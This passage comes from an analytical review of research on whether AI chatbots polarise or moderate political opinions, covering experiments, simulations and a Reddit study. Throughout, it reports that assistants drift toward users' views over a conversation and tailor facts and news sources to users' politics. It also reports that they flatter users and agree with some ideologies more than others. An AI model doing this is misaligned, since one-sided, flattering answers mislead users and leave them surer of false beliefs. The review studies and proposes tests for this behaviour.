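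If the rise is real, opinions must have spread out mainly within the parties. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear more often than human opponents would, but did not test this. They also don't report how many conversations presented both sides. A "discussion partner" might give a two-sided answer, raise objections, or ask the user questions and praise the replies. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the default assistants, and can't show whether balanced answers narrowed or widened differences of opinion.

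The rise could also have come from merely thinking about the topic, because the travel group spent those ten minutes on something else. Kuhn and Lao suspected that such thinking can change attitudes. A third group that wrote about the topic without a chatbot would have helped to separate this effect from the chatbot's.

Hewitt and colleagues also found no overall difference between the six models' effects on opinions, although participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than the others. Their test compared the models within each topic, and only about 43 people per topic discussed policy with each model, so it could have missed small or moderate differences.

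*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) provides some support for the sycophancy explanation. In that experiment, people who talked with a standard chatbot changed their opinions only 0.12 points more than people who read fixed statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot's stated position moved by 1.2 points more, and most of the convergence between the two came from the chatbot. A user who argues with an assistant like this may think her argument convinced it.

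An assistant with a consistent stance might affect opinions differently. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's opinions shifted in spoken conversations with a model that had not been instructed to persuade them. The size and direction of the shift depended on the stance in the conversation, and one stance strongly affected even people who initially opposed it.

### A slant in historical summaries

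A default assistant's text can also lean one way without expressing a political opinion. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led universities to establish ethnic studies departments. Participants were randomly assigned to read either Wikipedia's summaries or ones by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Some of the GPT-4o summaries were deliberately given a liberal or conservative framing, while others used the model's default framing. All were factually accurate.

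Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summaries | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | -0.13 |

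The default result is only just statistically significant. If the four groups were about the same size, its standard error was about 0.05 points, half the size of the effect. Shu and colleagues also analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. They found no significant effect of the default summaries on any of them, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence of no effect in each case. These findings are hard to reconcile with an effect on the whole sample.

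The "default" summaries also weren't quite what an ordinary user would get, because the researchers had told the model to act as a historian and teacher. They report that the model still tended to frame similar events in a liberal way when given a simpler instruction. The comparison with Wikipedia shows that the two texts had different effects, but it doesn't show which was neutral.

Daniel Karell, the senior researcher, expected the experiment to find no effect. In an interview for *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), he said that the effect probably appeared because few people had heard of these events, and that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have changed nobody's mind. This suggests that default assistants influence people most on questions where they have no settled view. Yale University's *AI's hidden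 bias* (2026) quotes him as saying that the effects could compound for frequent users, but the experiment tested only the effect of a single reading.

This kind of influence need not polarise people. The liberal framing moved liberals, moderates and conservatives to the left by similar amounts (0.21, 0.18 and 0.19 points), so it would have left the gap between them almost unchanged. The conservative framing moved conservatives 0.17 points to the right and had no measurable effect on liberals, so it probably widened the gap, even though it didn't push anyone to the left. An assistant that follows a user's request for a conservative account of history could have the same effect.

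### The case that chatbots moderate opinions

The best-known case for optimism comes from the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) reproduces the start of his argument, published on 28 March 2026. He argues that media such as the printing press and TikTok let more people publish, which amplifies radical voices, while media such as radio and television are expensive to enter and favour the views of elites and experts. He expects chatbots to be like radio and television. The writer Dan Williams had made a similar argument earlier that month, and Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026) quotes his claim that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion".

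In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tested this idea using tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Burn-Murdoch reports that every major chatbot nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok nudged them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism, beliefs that are over-represented among people who post on social media.

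The word "people" needs some explanation, because no member of the public seems to have talked to a chatbot for this analysis. In UnHerd (2026), the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch describes the method as a series of conversations between chatbots and simulated users, which were themselves language models. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion with a weighted average:

new opinion = 0.8 × user's opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

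If this description is right, the formula determines much of the result. The table below shows the new positions the formula gives for the four people from the earlier gun example, who start at 2, 4, 6 and 8, after they talk to a chatbot.

| Chatbot's answers to the four people | Their new positions | Party gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to everyone | 2.6, 4.2, 5.8, 7.4 | 3.2 | 1.79 |
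| Halfway between 5 and the person's view | 2.3, 4.1, 5.9, 7.7 | 3.6 | 2.01 |
| The person's own view | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 2.24 |
| More extreme than the person (0.5, 3.5, 6.5, 9.5) | 1.7, 3.9, 6.1, 8.3 | 4.4 | 2.46 |

A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer will reduce the gap and the standard deviation by 20%, whatever that answer is. Even a fairly sycophantic chatbot, like the one in the second row, will appear to reduce polarisation. The analysis can therefore show that chatbots' answers are less extreme than many people's views, but it assumes that people move towards those answers.

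Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% comes from a study of chatbots told to persuade, and that this study doesn't support applying the figure to everyone. Hewitt and colleagues found that default assistants changed opinions less than chatbots told to persuade. The formula also gives the chatbot the same influence over a committed partisan as over someone with no strong view. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, by contrast, a warning about political bias reduced a chatbot's influence by about a quarter.

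Rosen-Birch's other main criticism, that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy, is less convincing, because Burn-Murdoch reports that chatbots drew hardline partisans away from extreme beliefs even when the chatbots had information about users' political leanings. But a chatbot that stays moderate when a user says she is conservative may still start agreeing with her after she has argued with it for half an hour.

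The analysis is still useful evidence of what chatbots tell people. Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines instead of reading social media posts will probably see fewer false claims. Her opinions may not become more moderate, though. The only large experiment to test this with real people found no narrowing of the gap between the parties.

### The case that chatbots will polarise

The psychologists William Brady and Eli Finkel replied to the optimists in a newspaper commentary, *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. They accept that some chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but point out that researchers designed those chatbots to challenge people with evidence. Ordinary assistants tend to agree with their users, and Brady and Finkel expect advertising to strengthen this tendency.

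Brady and Finkel base this prediction on the history of social media. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube earned money from advertising, so they selected posts that kept people on the site. Posts that provoked outrage at the other side were good at this, and users learned to write more of them. None of the companies intended to polarise anyone. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks their annualised revenue exceeded $100 million. OpenAI promises that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel consider this irrelevant, because a company that profits from long conversations has a reason to make its assistant flattering even if advertisers never influence its answers.

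This is a forecast, presented without evidence that advertising has already changed ChatGPT's political answers. It also depends on how much people enjoy political flattery. Readers in the study by Stray and colleagues liked balanced answers only slightly less than ones that took their side, but even a small difference could matter to a company if it affects how often people come back.

Evidence from social media suggests that a feed designed to hold attention can change political opinions, but not necessarily by driving the two sides apart. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of X (formerly Twitter) to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved users' opinions to the right.

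### Reddit after the launch of ChatGPT

People also use assistants to write political comments that others read. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effects of this in 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum.

They scored each comment from -1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those of Democrats and Republicans in Congress. "Gun violence" counts as a Democratic phrase, for example, and "illegal immigrants" as a Republican one. They then compared comments from the three months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with comments from the three months after it. Since political talk may change every winter, they subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier:

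effect = (after - before, 2022–23) - (after - before, 2021–22)

This is called a difference-in-differences design. It gives the effect of ChatGPT only if nothing else made the two winters differ.

Comments by liberal authors became 0.003 points more liberal, and comments by conservative authors 0.003 points more conservative. Scores are so tightly bunched that a shift of this size would put a middling liberal or conservative comment among the most extreme 30% on its own side. Comments also became slightly less toxic, by about 0.002 points on a scale from 0 to 1 where the average was 0.173. Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made discussion more polarised in content but more civil in tone.

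The finding about content has a serious weakness. The researchers classed authors as liberal or conservative by their comments from June through November 2021. That period includes all of the "before" period for the comparison winter, so regression to the mean could produce the result by itself.

Suppose an author has no real leaning but happened to use liberal phrases that autumn, for an average score of -0.003. The researchers would class this author as liberal. In the following months the average would return to 0, a change of +0.003 in the comparison winter. A year later, the author's average would be about 0 both before and after the launch, so the change would be 0. Subtracting the first change from the second gives 0 - 0.003 = -0.003, as though ChatGPT had made the author more liberal. Authors classed as conservative would likewise appear to have become more conservative.

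This bias would be largest among people who rarely comment, because a few comments give an unreliable average. Wang and colleagues found much larger shifts among less active commenters, which they attribute to this group using ChatGPT more. They also tested false launch dates and found no polarisation, but a bias that starts when the classification period ends might not appear at those dates. Classifying commenters only by their comments from June to August 2021 would remove the overlap and show how much of the effect remains.

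The fall in toxicity doesn't have this problem, because the researchers did not sort authors by toxicity. But the United States held midterm elections three weeks before the launch and had no national election the year before, so toxicity may have fallen because people calmed down after the vote. The tests that Wang and colleagues describe for the midterms concern political slant, not toxicity, so they don't rule this out.

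The researchers attribute the polarisation to ChatGPT helping people write replies that echo the post they are answering. Replies that looked AI-written did move further towards the original post's position than other replies. Such echoing would make discussions among like-minded people more extreme and soften exchanges between opponents. However, the researchers counted a comment as "LLM-assisted" if a 2019 detector scored it among the 30% least human. The true share was presumably far smaller in the first three months after ChatGPT's launch, so people probably wrote many of these comments without help.

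*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* reports two experiments with simulated discussion threads that provide better evidence that AI text can shape people's comments. People who saw AI summaries of a thread wrote better comments, and their wording moved closer to the summary's, but they took less part in the discussion.

Wang and colleagues measured what people wrote, which they acknowledge may differ from what those people believed. Their explanation also doesn't involve anyone reading a balanced answer. A liberal who asks ChatGPT to help her agree with another liberal's post is asking for one side, and OpenAI's rules allow ChatGPT to give it.

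### Studies that last longer than one conversation

Most of the experiments with people measured opinions immediately after a single conversation or text. Someone who asks an assistant about politics every week for a year might change their views much more, or might stop noticing its political answers.

Records of real conversations cover longer periods. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares AI conversations from just before and just after news organisations called the 2024 US presidential election. Politics came up more often after the result, and American users in particular changed how often they took sides and used emotional language. This is evidence of how people bring their politics to an assistant, not of how its answers affect them. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that such records are more realistic than laboratory experiments but can't establish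 causes, and that many of the records belong to the companies that run the chatbots.

The longer experiments have tested chatbots other than ordinary assistants. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) included a longitudinal experiment, but its chatbots simulated contact with the other party. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month field experiment on everyday use. It contrasts two possibilities, that assistants moderate people's views through deliberation or that they mirror them, and argues that nobody has adequately tested either over a politically meaningful period.

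An AI company could run such a test much as Gauthier's team did on X. It could randomly give consenting users either the usual assistant or one that presents both sides of every contested political question. It would survey them before the experiment, after two months and after a year. Researchers would also need to read a sample of the conversations to check that the second assistant kept presenting both sides after users argued with it.

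## How agreement with the user removes balance during a conversation

An assistant can present both sides of an issue at the start of a conversation and only the user's side a few questions later. It learns more about the user's beliefs from each message, and language models tend to agree with or flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Its answers can become one-sided even if every statement in them is true.

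### One conversation about gun laws

In an invented example, a woman asks an assistant whether stricter gun laws are a good idea, without saying what she thinks. The assistant gives her three arguments for and three against.

She replies that a waiting period would surely stop people from buying a gun in a moment of despair, and asks how many lives it would save. She has revealed her view by saying "surely", and her question is now about one benefit of one law. The assistant describes three studies that found fewer suicides and adds one caveat about their methods.

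Next she writes that this is what she thought, and asks why opponents ignore the evidence. A balanced answer would question whether they do and explain their reasons. Instead, the assistant sympathises and offers two explanations, lobbying and party loyalty. She has now read eight points that favour her side and four that don't, and the last answer contained nothing from the other side.

She then asks for a message to persuade her brother, who opposes such laws, and gets a good one-sided letter.

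A week later she starts a new conversation and asks what would make schools safer. The assistant has stored a note that she supports stricter gun laws. Its answer begins with safe gun storage and leaves out armed guards, although her question gave it no reason to do either.

Her brother could have asked the same first question, received the same balanced answer, and still ended up with the opposite selection of facts.

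The letter was the only thing she asked to be one-sided, so under OpenAI's rules the answer about opponents' motives should have stayed objective. The answer about lives saved is harder to judge. She asked about a benefit, so a paragraph on constitutional rights would have been off the subject, and answers lose some balance simply because the questions are narrower.

Models drift like this in tests. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), simulated users pressed models over five turns while another model judged the position taken in each answer. The position was the same at the start and end in only 31.5% of conversations. When the user had taken a side, the model moved from a different position to the user's in 44.0% of conversations. In these conversations, the model most often started out neutral.

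Sometimes a model's first answer already favours the user's view, so there is no drift to observe. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that ten models changed their stance in response to the user's choice of terms, the assumptions in a question, or a stated ideology.

### What agreement does to people's opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people in three experiments with 3,285 participants. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly gave the chatbot instructions to validate participants' views, instructions to disagree, or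 no instructions. A control group talked with it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and the third added Claude and Gemini.

According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, chatbots that agreed with users raised the extremity of their attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04, while chatbots that disagreed lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These are small changes from one short chat. But if agreement makes supporters and opponents more extreme by the same amount, the gap between them grows by twice that amount.

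The chatbot without instructions did not significantly raise extremity compared with the control group, although the researchers had predicted it would. The experiments therefore show how agreement affects people, but they do not show that default assistants agree enough to have that effect. A short conversation may also end before an assistant has drifted far toward agreeing with the user.

Iyer's early summary describes the disagreeable chatbot as meant to challenge people's views, while Hedrih describes it as questioning their beliefs and opening them up to other perspectives. Hedrih's description is milder, somewhere between a counter-argument and a two-sided answer, so it is unclear how much of the moderation came from the chatbot arguing with people.

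Participants consistently preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose to interact with them. They considered these chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. The woman in the example would probably not notice that the answers she received had become one-sided, and might rate the later ones as fairer than the first. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings would reward one-sided answers. However, participants were choosing between agreeable and disagreeable chatbots, so the result doesn't contradict the finding by Stray and colleagues that people like two-sided answers almost as much as ones that take their side.

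### Facts matter more than flattery

Agreement can mean praising the user or giving her facts that support her view. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the two by having some chatbots provide facts and others only validate or disagree. Agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme views than disagreeable ones only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

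This comparison can't show how much of the difference came from supporting facts raising extremity and how much from opposing facts lowering it. But two other experiments also suggest that content matters more than tone. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports one on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates instead of choosing one. Slanted information strongly affected people's attitudes to the system, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew about it.

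The other experiment concerned personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and that a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to take responsibility. Lee told reporters that changing the tone but not the content made no difference (Fortune, 2026).

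An assistant that stopped complimenting its users but still chose facts to suit them would therefore probably entrench their views almost as much. It would also be harder to catch, because missing facts are less noticeable than compliments.

### Why confirming evidence makes people surer but not more accurate

One-sided facts can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this with Bayes' rule. A person has some initial evidence, d₀, and considers several hypotheses, h. She picks one of them, h*, and mentions it to a chatbot, which replies with new evidence, d₁. She then updates her beliefs:

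p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and p(d₁ | h) is the probability of the new evidence if h is true.

An unbiased chatbot ignores her guess and draws its evidence from the world. With enough such evidence, she will settle on the truth if it is among her hypotheses. A sycophantic chatbot draws its evidence from p(d | h*), the distribution she would expect if her guess h* were right. Each example seems to confirm her guess, so she becomes surer of it whether or not it is true.

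This could polarise the woman and the man in the earlier example, who thought it 75% and 25% likely that waiting periods reduce suicides. Suppose the assistant gives each of them three accurate findings that support their own view, and each finding doubles their odds that the view is right.

| Findings read (invented numbers) | Woman | Man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
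| One | 86% | 14% | 71 points |
| Two | 92% | 8% | 85 points |
| Three | 96% | 4% | 92 points |

One of them is now almost certain of something false, though every finding was accurate and neither discounted any evidence. Their mistake was to assume that the assistant had given them a fair sample. If the woman had known that the assistant would find three supporting studies whatever the truth was, she would have learned nothing from them and stayed at 75%.

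Batista and Griffiths also prove that such conversations bring people as a group no closer to the truth. Suppose many people start with the same evidence, and each hypothesis is picked as often as that evidence makes it probable. Averaged over all of them, belief in each hypothesis after the chatbot's reply is exactly what it was before:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Individuals become surer, but of different things.

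*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents an economic model of an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and pleasing the person it advises. Users who expect the resulting political slant can correct for it, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. Users who don't expect the slant mistake it for information.

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory on 557 people using a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out its rule, which was that all three numbers are even. A natural guess is the narrower rule "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fitted the true rule.

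| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | -20.6 |
| At random | 29.5% | -56.8 |

Without instructions on which sequences to give, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. Random sequences worked best, with about twice as many people finding the rule as when the sequences were chosen to contradict their guess. This suggests that giving people representative evidence works better than always opposing them, though more people in the random group dropped out before the final rating.

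The number puzzle result may not apply to gun control, where GPT-4o without instructions did not make people more extreme. The companies train their models to be balanced about politics but perhaps not about number sequences, and people are harder to persuade on a subject they already have views about. Researchers have also used simulated users to test whether default assistants select political facts to suit the user.

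### Where ChatGPT and Grok tailored their answers

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a language model play five characters, from far left to far right, in three tones: confrontational, curious and sympathetic. The characters argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines in early 2026, without stating their ideology. In 60–90% of conversations, the chatbot came to agree with the character's initial view.

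That range probably overstates the problem. The model playing the character decided when the chatbot had agreed, and a fair assistant should accept some of the characters' views, such as the liberal character's belief that American elections are overwhelmingly secure. Better evidence comes from factual questions that the researchers asked in the same words after every conversation.

| Question | ChatGPT | Grok |
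|---|---|---|
| Did many illegal immigrants vote in the 2020 presidential election? | Flatly denied it to centrists and liberals over 85% of the time, and to the far-right character 60–70% | Flatly denied it to liberals about 75% of the time, and to the far-right character about 65% |
| What is the main cause of global warming? | Rarely mentioned natural causes, whatever the character's politics | Mentioned them slightly more often to conservatives |
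| Do vaccines do more harm than good? | Said no to nearly everyone | Said no to nearly everyone, slightly less often to the far right |

On elections, the chatbots tended to hedge for conservatives, for example by acknowledging "concerns" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the vaccine question left less room for hedging. When they asked the chatbots for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 instead, the answers varied with the character's politics on more topics.

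Recommendations of news sources varied much more. Grok gave 95% of its recommendations of right-wing outlets to the two conservative characters and 81% of those of left-wing outlets to the two liberal ones. Equal treatment would have given each pair 40%. These recommendations may matter more than a hedged answer, because they affect what the user reads after the conversation ends.

Most of the tailoring happened early. The similarity between the chatbot's text and the character's was mostly between 0.65 and 0.80, where 1 means identical, and it rose by only 0.0016 with each further turn. A user may therefore get a tailored answer after a single revealing message.

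The characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, so Bisbee and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper limit. They also analysed 7,674 real political conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, excluding requests for a particular viewpoint. They scored the vocabulary of both users and ChatGPT from -1 (liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to 1 (conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant"). When a user's score was one unit higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 higher on average. ChatGPT therefore tends to use its users' words, but it could do so and still present both sides of an issue.

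### What memory adds

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students ask a chatbot their usual questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then compared models' answers with and without these conversations as context.

The first test covered personal advice, using situations in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A short profile of the user, like the memory that chatbots store, made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 percentage points more likely to find no fault with the user. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but GPT-5.1 did not measurably change. Adding unrelated conversations also raised the rate, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama 4 Scout, so for some models part of the problem had nothing to do with the user.

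The political results were weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a policy the government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely the answer matched their own views. The history made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model could infer the student's politics. A very accurate inference raised the match by about a quarter to half a point compared with none.

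Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* presents agreement as growing over long conversations. But the researchers compared full conversation history with no history, so they can't tell whether agreement increased from the first week to the second. They also didn't test memory profiles on political questions, so the effect there could be as large as it was for advice, or there could be none.

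Personalisation may not affect every kind of sycophancy equally. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate. Personalisation made the models more emotionally supportive, but its effect on whether they judged independently depended on the role they were playing.

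### Models don't agree with everyone equally

In the invented example, the woman and her brother would each get an assistant that agreed with them. A November 2026 study, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, casts doubt on whether assistants would agree with both of them equally. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues simulated users arguing with four open models from the Qwen and Llama families and recorded how often the models endorsed the users' arguments.

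| Simulated user | First answer | Fifth answer |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 48.2% | 81.9% |
| Radical right-wing | 8.8% | 18.6% |

The models endorsed both users' arguments more often as the users persisted, but the increase was far larger for the left-wing user. Left-wing users often defended positions the models already favoured, so the researchers also assigned both kinds of user the same conservative positions. By the fifth answer, the models endorsed the left-wing user's arguments 37.0% of the time and the radical right-wing user's 10.8%. Because both users were defending the same positions, this gap can't be explained just by the models agreeing with whoever was speaking or favouring progressive conclusions.

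The models also agreed much less with arguments from real people. In replayed debates from the website Debate.org, 62.8% of their final answers challenged the user. The simulated users probably won more agreement because they had instructions to keep pressing their point. The political difference remained, but further training on text from Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, largely removed it in one model and slightly reversed it in another.

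An assistant that agrees with one side more than the other could move both sides in the same direction, as in the earlier example of parallel persuasion. If it agrees with supporters of stricter gun laws and argues with opponents, the supporters may become more extreme and the opponents more moderate, while the gap between them stays the same. The researchers did not test ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which may not share this pattern.

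### How to test a whole conversation

Anthropic's paired-prompt test and OpenAI's slanted-question test both score single replies. OpenAI's test can detect an assistant that mirrors a question's slant in its first reply, but neither test would detect an assistant that starts with a balanced answer and drops the opposing case by its third reply.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics during a conversation. A simulated user reveals a political identity over seven messages, then asks a test question. The user presses for a direct answer in the same way regardless of identity, so any difference in the response must come from what the user revealed earlier. The model is then asked to place the user on a political scale from 0 to 10, which shows whether it detected the identity. In the abortion conversations,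 the user finally switches to gun control, which can show whether tailoring carries over to a new topic.

To test balance, researchers could use three users who start with the same neutral question: a supporter of stricter gun laws, an opponent, and someone who asks equally narrow follow-up questions without revealing a view. The third is necessary because narrower questions reduce balance for legitimate reasons. They would measure:

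- how much of each answer goes to the strongest case against the user's view
- which facts and sources one user receives and the others don't
- how confidently the model states the same fact to each user
- whether these differences persist in a new conversation with memory switched on

Tests of balance would need to report the first and last answers as well as the average. If the opposing case takes up 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of five successive answers, the average of 30% doesn't show that it has almost disappeared by the end. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports a similar problem with steering a model towards particular values. In several conditions, the steering worked in the first answer or on average but had faded by the end of the conversation. It also worked better in the direction the model already favoured, so a test has to include users on both sides.

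A model may change its answer because the user made a good point rather than because it is sycophantic. To tell the difference, researchers could have the supporter and the opponent raise the same objection to the same study and check whether the model gives it equal weight. They could also apply the other measures to existing transcripts, such as those from the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, to see whether the people whose opinions became more extreme were the ones whose chatbots had stopped mentioning the other side.

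## Chatbots that argue against the user's view

If a chatbot can make people's views more extreme by agreeing with them, it might moderate those views by disagreeing. Rathje and colleagues found that their disagreeable chatbots moderated users' views to some extent, and other researchers have tested chatbots that give each user only the case against their position.

An experiment on conspiracy theories inspired much of this work. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 believers, whose belief fell by about 20%. The researchers could be fairly confident about which way people's views ought to move, whereas on immigration or gun laws that is part of the dispute.

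### Effects on opinions

Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans in early 2025. Participants gave their opinions on gun regulation, energy policy, the budget deficit and the war in Ukraine, then wrote a few sentences defending their most extreme opinion. A chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini argued against that opinion until they had sent at least six messages, while a control group chatted about firefighters.

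Counter-arguments reduced attitude extremity by about 0.27 standard deviations, or roughly 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with the control group. This result depends on pooling the two experiments. In the first experiment alone, the differences between groups could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.24).

Extremity fell by about 0.6 points on average across all the groups, which implies that it also fell by roughly 0.4 points in the control group, who talked about firefighters. This was probably regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked each person's most extreme answer. Without a control group, the effect of the counter-arguments would have looked about twice as large as it was.

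Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to take a middle position on US support for Ukraine. In December 2024, 811 Americans said what the next administration should do, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter excluded anyone who chose the midpoint, 4, which meant keeping support at its current level. The others talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. In the treatment group, the chatbot tried to persuade participants to choose 4.

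| After the conversation | Chatbot arguing for the midpoint | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the midpoint | 32.8% | 9.1% |
| Same distance | 62.6% | 84.2% |
| Further from the midpoint | 4.6% | 6.7% |

The average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.39 points, or 0.42 standard deviations, relative to the control group. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from 1.86 to 1.58 points in the treatment group and hardly changed in the control group.

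Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to validate participants' opinions and leave them more confident. The experiment therefore compares a chatbot that disagreed with one that agreed. This may not be much of a problem, because the agreeable chatbot moved few people in either direction. But if people would otherwise have drifted towards the midpoint, as Hruschka and Appel's control group did, the validation may have cancelled that drift and made the persuasive chatbot look more effective than it was.

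About a month later, Walter surveyed 70% of the participants again, using a different account name and survey design so that they would not connect the follow-up with the experiment. The effect was still statistically significant, which makes it unlikely that people had just given the answers they thought the researcher wanted.

### A conversation or a single message

A chatbot can respond to each user's objections, which a leaflet can't, so one might expect conversations to persuade better than text. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found little sign of this. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) and on political topics in school teaching (1,819 participants), in one of four ways:

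- a single general message
- a single message tailored to the reader's background and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which the chatbot argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change

Opinions generally moved 2.5 to 4 percentage points in the direction of the argument, compared with control groups. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points between the four approaches, but neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the general message. The interview was often the weakest approach, and on immigration it had no significant effect.

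Some of this persuasion probably made people more extreme, because more than a quarter of the participants started out neutral and the chatbot gave them the case for one side.

In Walter's second experiment, in August 2025, 838 people gave their opinions on whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. Some then talked with a chatbot, and some with a participant from the other side, who would earn $1 for moving them towards the midpoint. Others read a list of arguments. On average, all three groups ended up closer to the midpoint, and the differences between them were not significant. Every group received persuasion, so regression to the mean could account for part of the movement.

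The list was the same one that Walter gave the human persuaders, with five arguments for immigration and five against, so its readers apparently saw both sides. That would make it the closest thing to a two-sided answer in these experiments. Its readers moved at least as far as users of a chatbot that could choose its arguments to suit each person, but they also reported understanding their opponents less well than before, which the chatbot's users did not. Showing that the list caused either change would require an untreated group.

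Participants who said they had learned something new, and those who trusted the source, moved further towards the midpoint. How much they enjoyed the experience made no detectable difference. In the chatbot conversations, people moved less when the chatbot made more arguments. Walter suspects that the extra arguments added little information, but the chatbot may also have argued longest with the people who would not change their minds.

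### Effects on certainty

Counter-arguments can also make people less sure of views they still hold. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people who talked with GPT-4 about issues such as housing, immigration and the economy. The researchers told GPT-4 to strengthen people's views, weaken them, or talk about something non-political. Attempts to weaken people's views lowered their confidence for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect.

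Sevi and Mekik appear to describe the same experiment in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*. They report that confidence fell by about four percentage points among the 1,293 people who answered both surveys, which is a small reduction in entrenchment.

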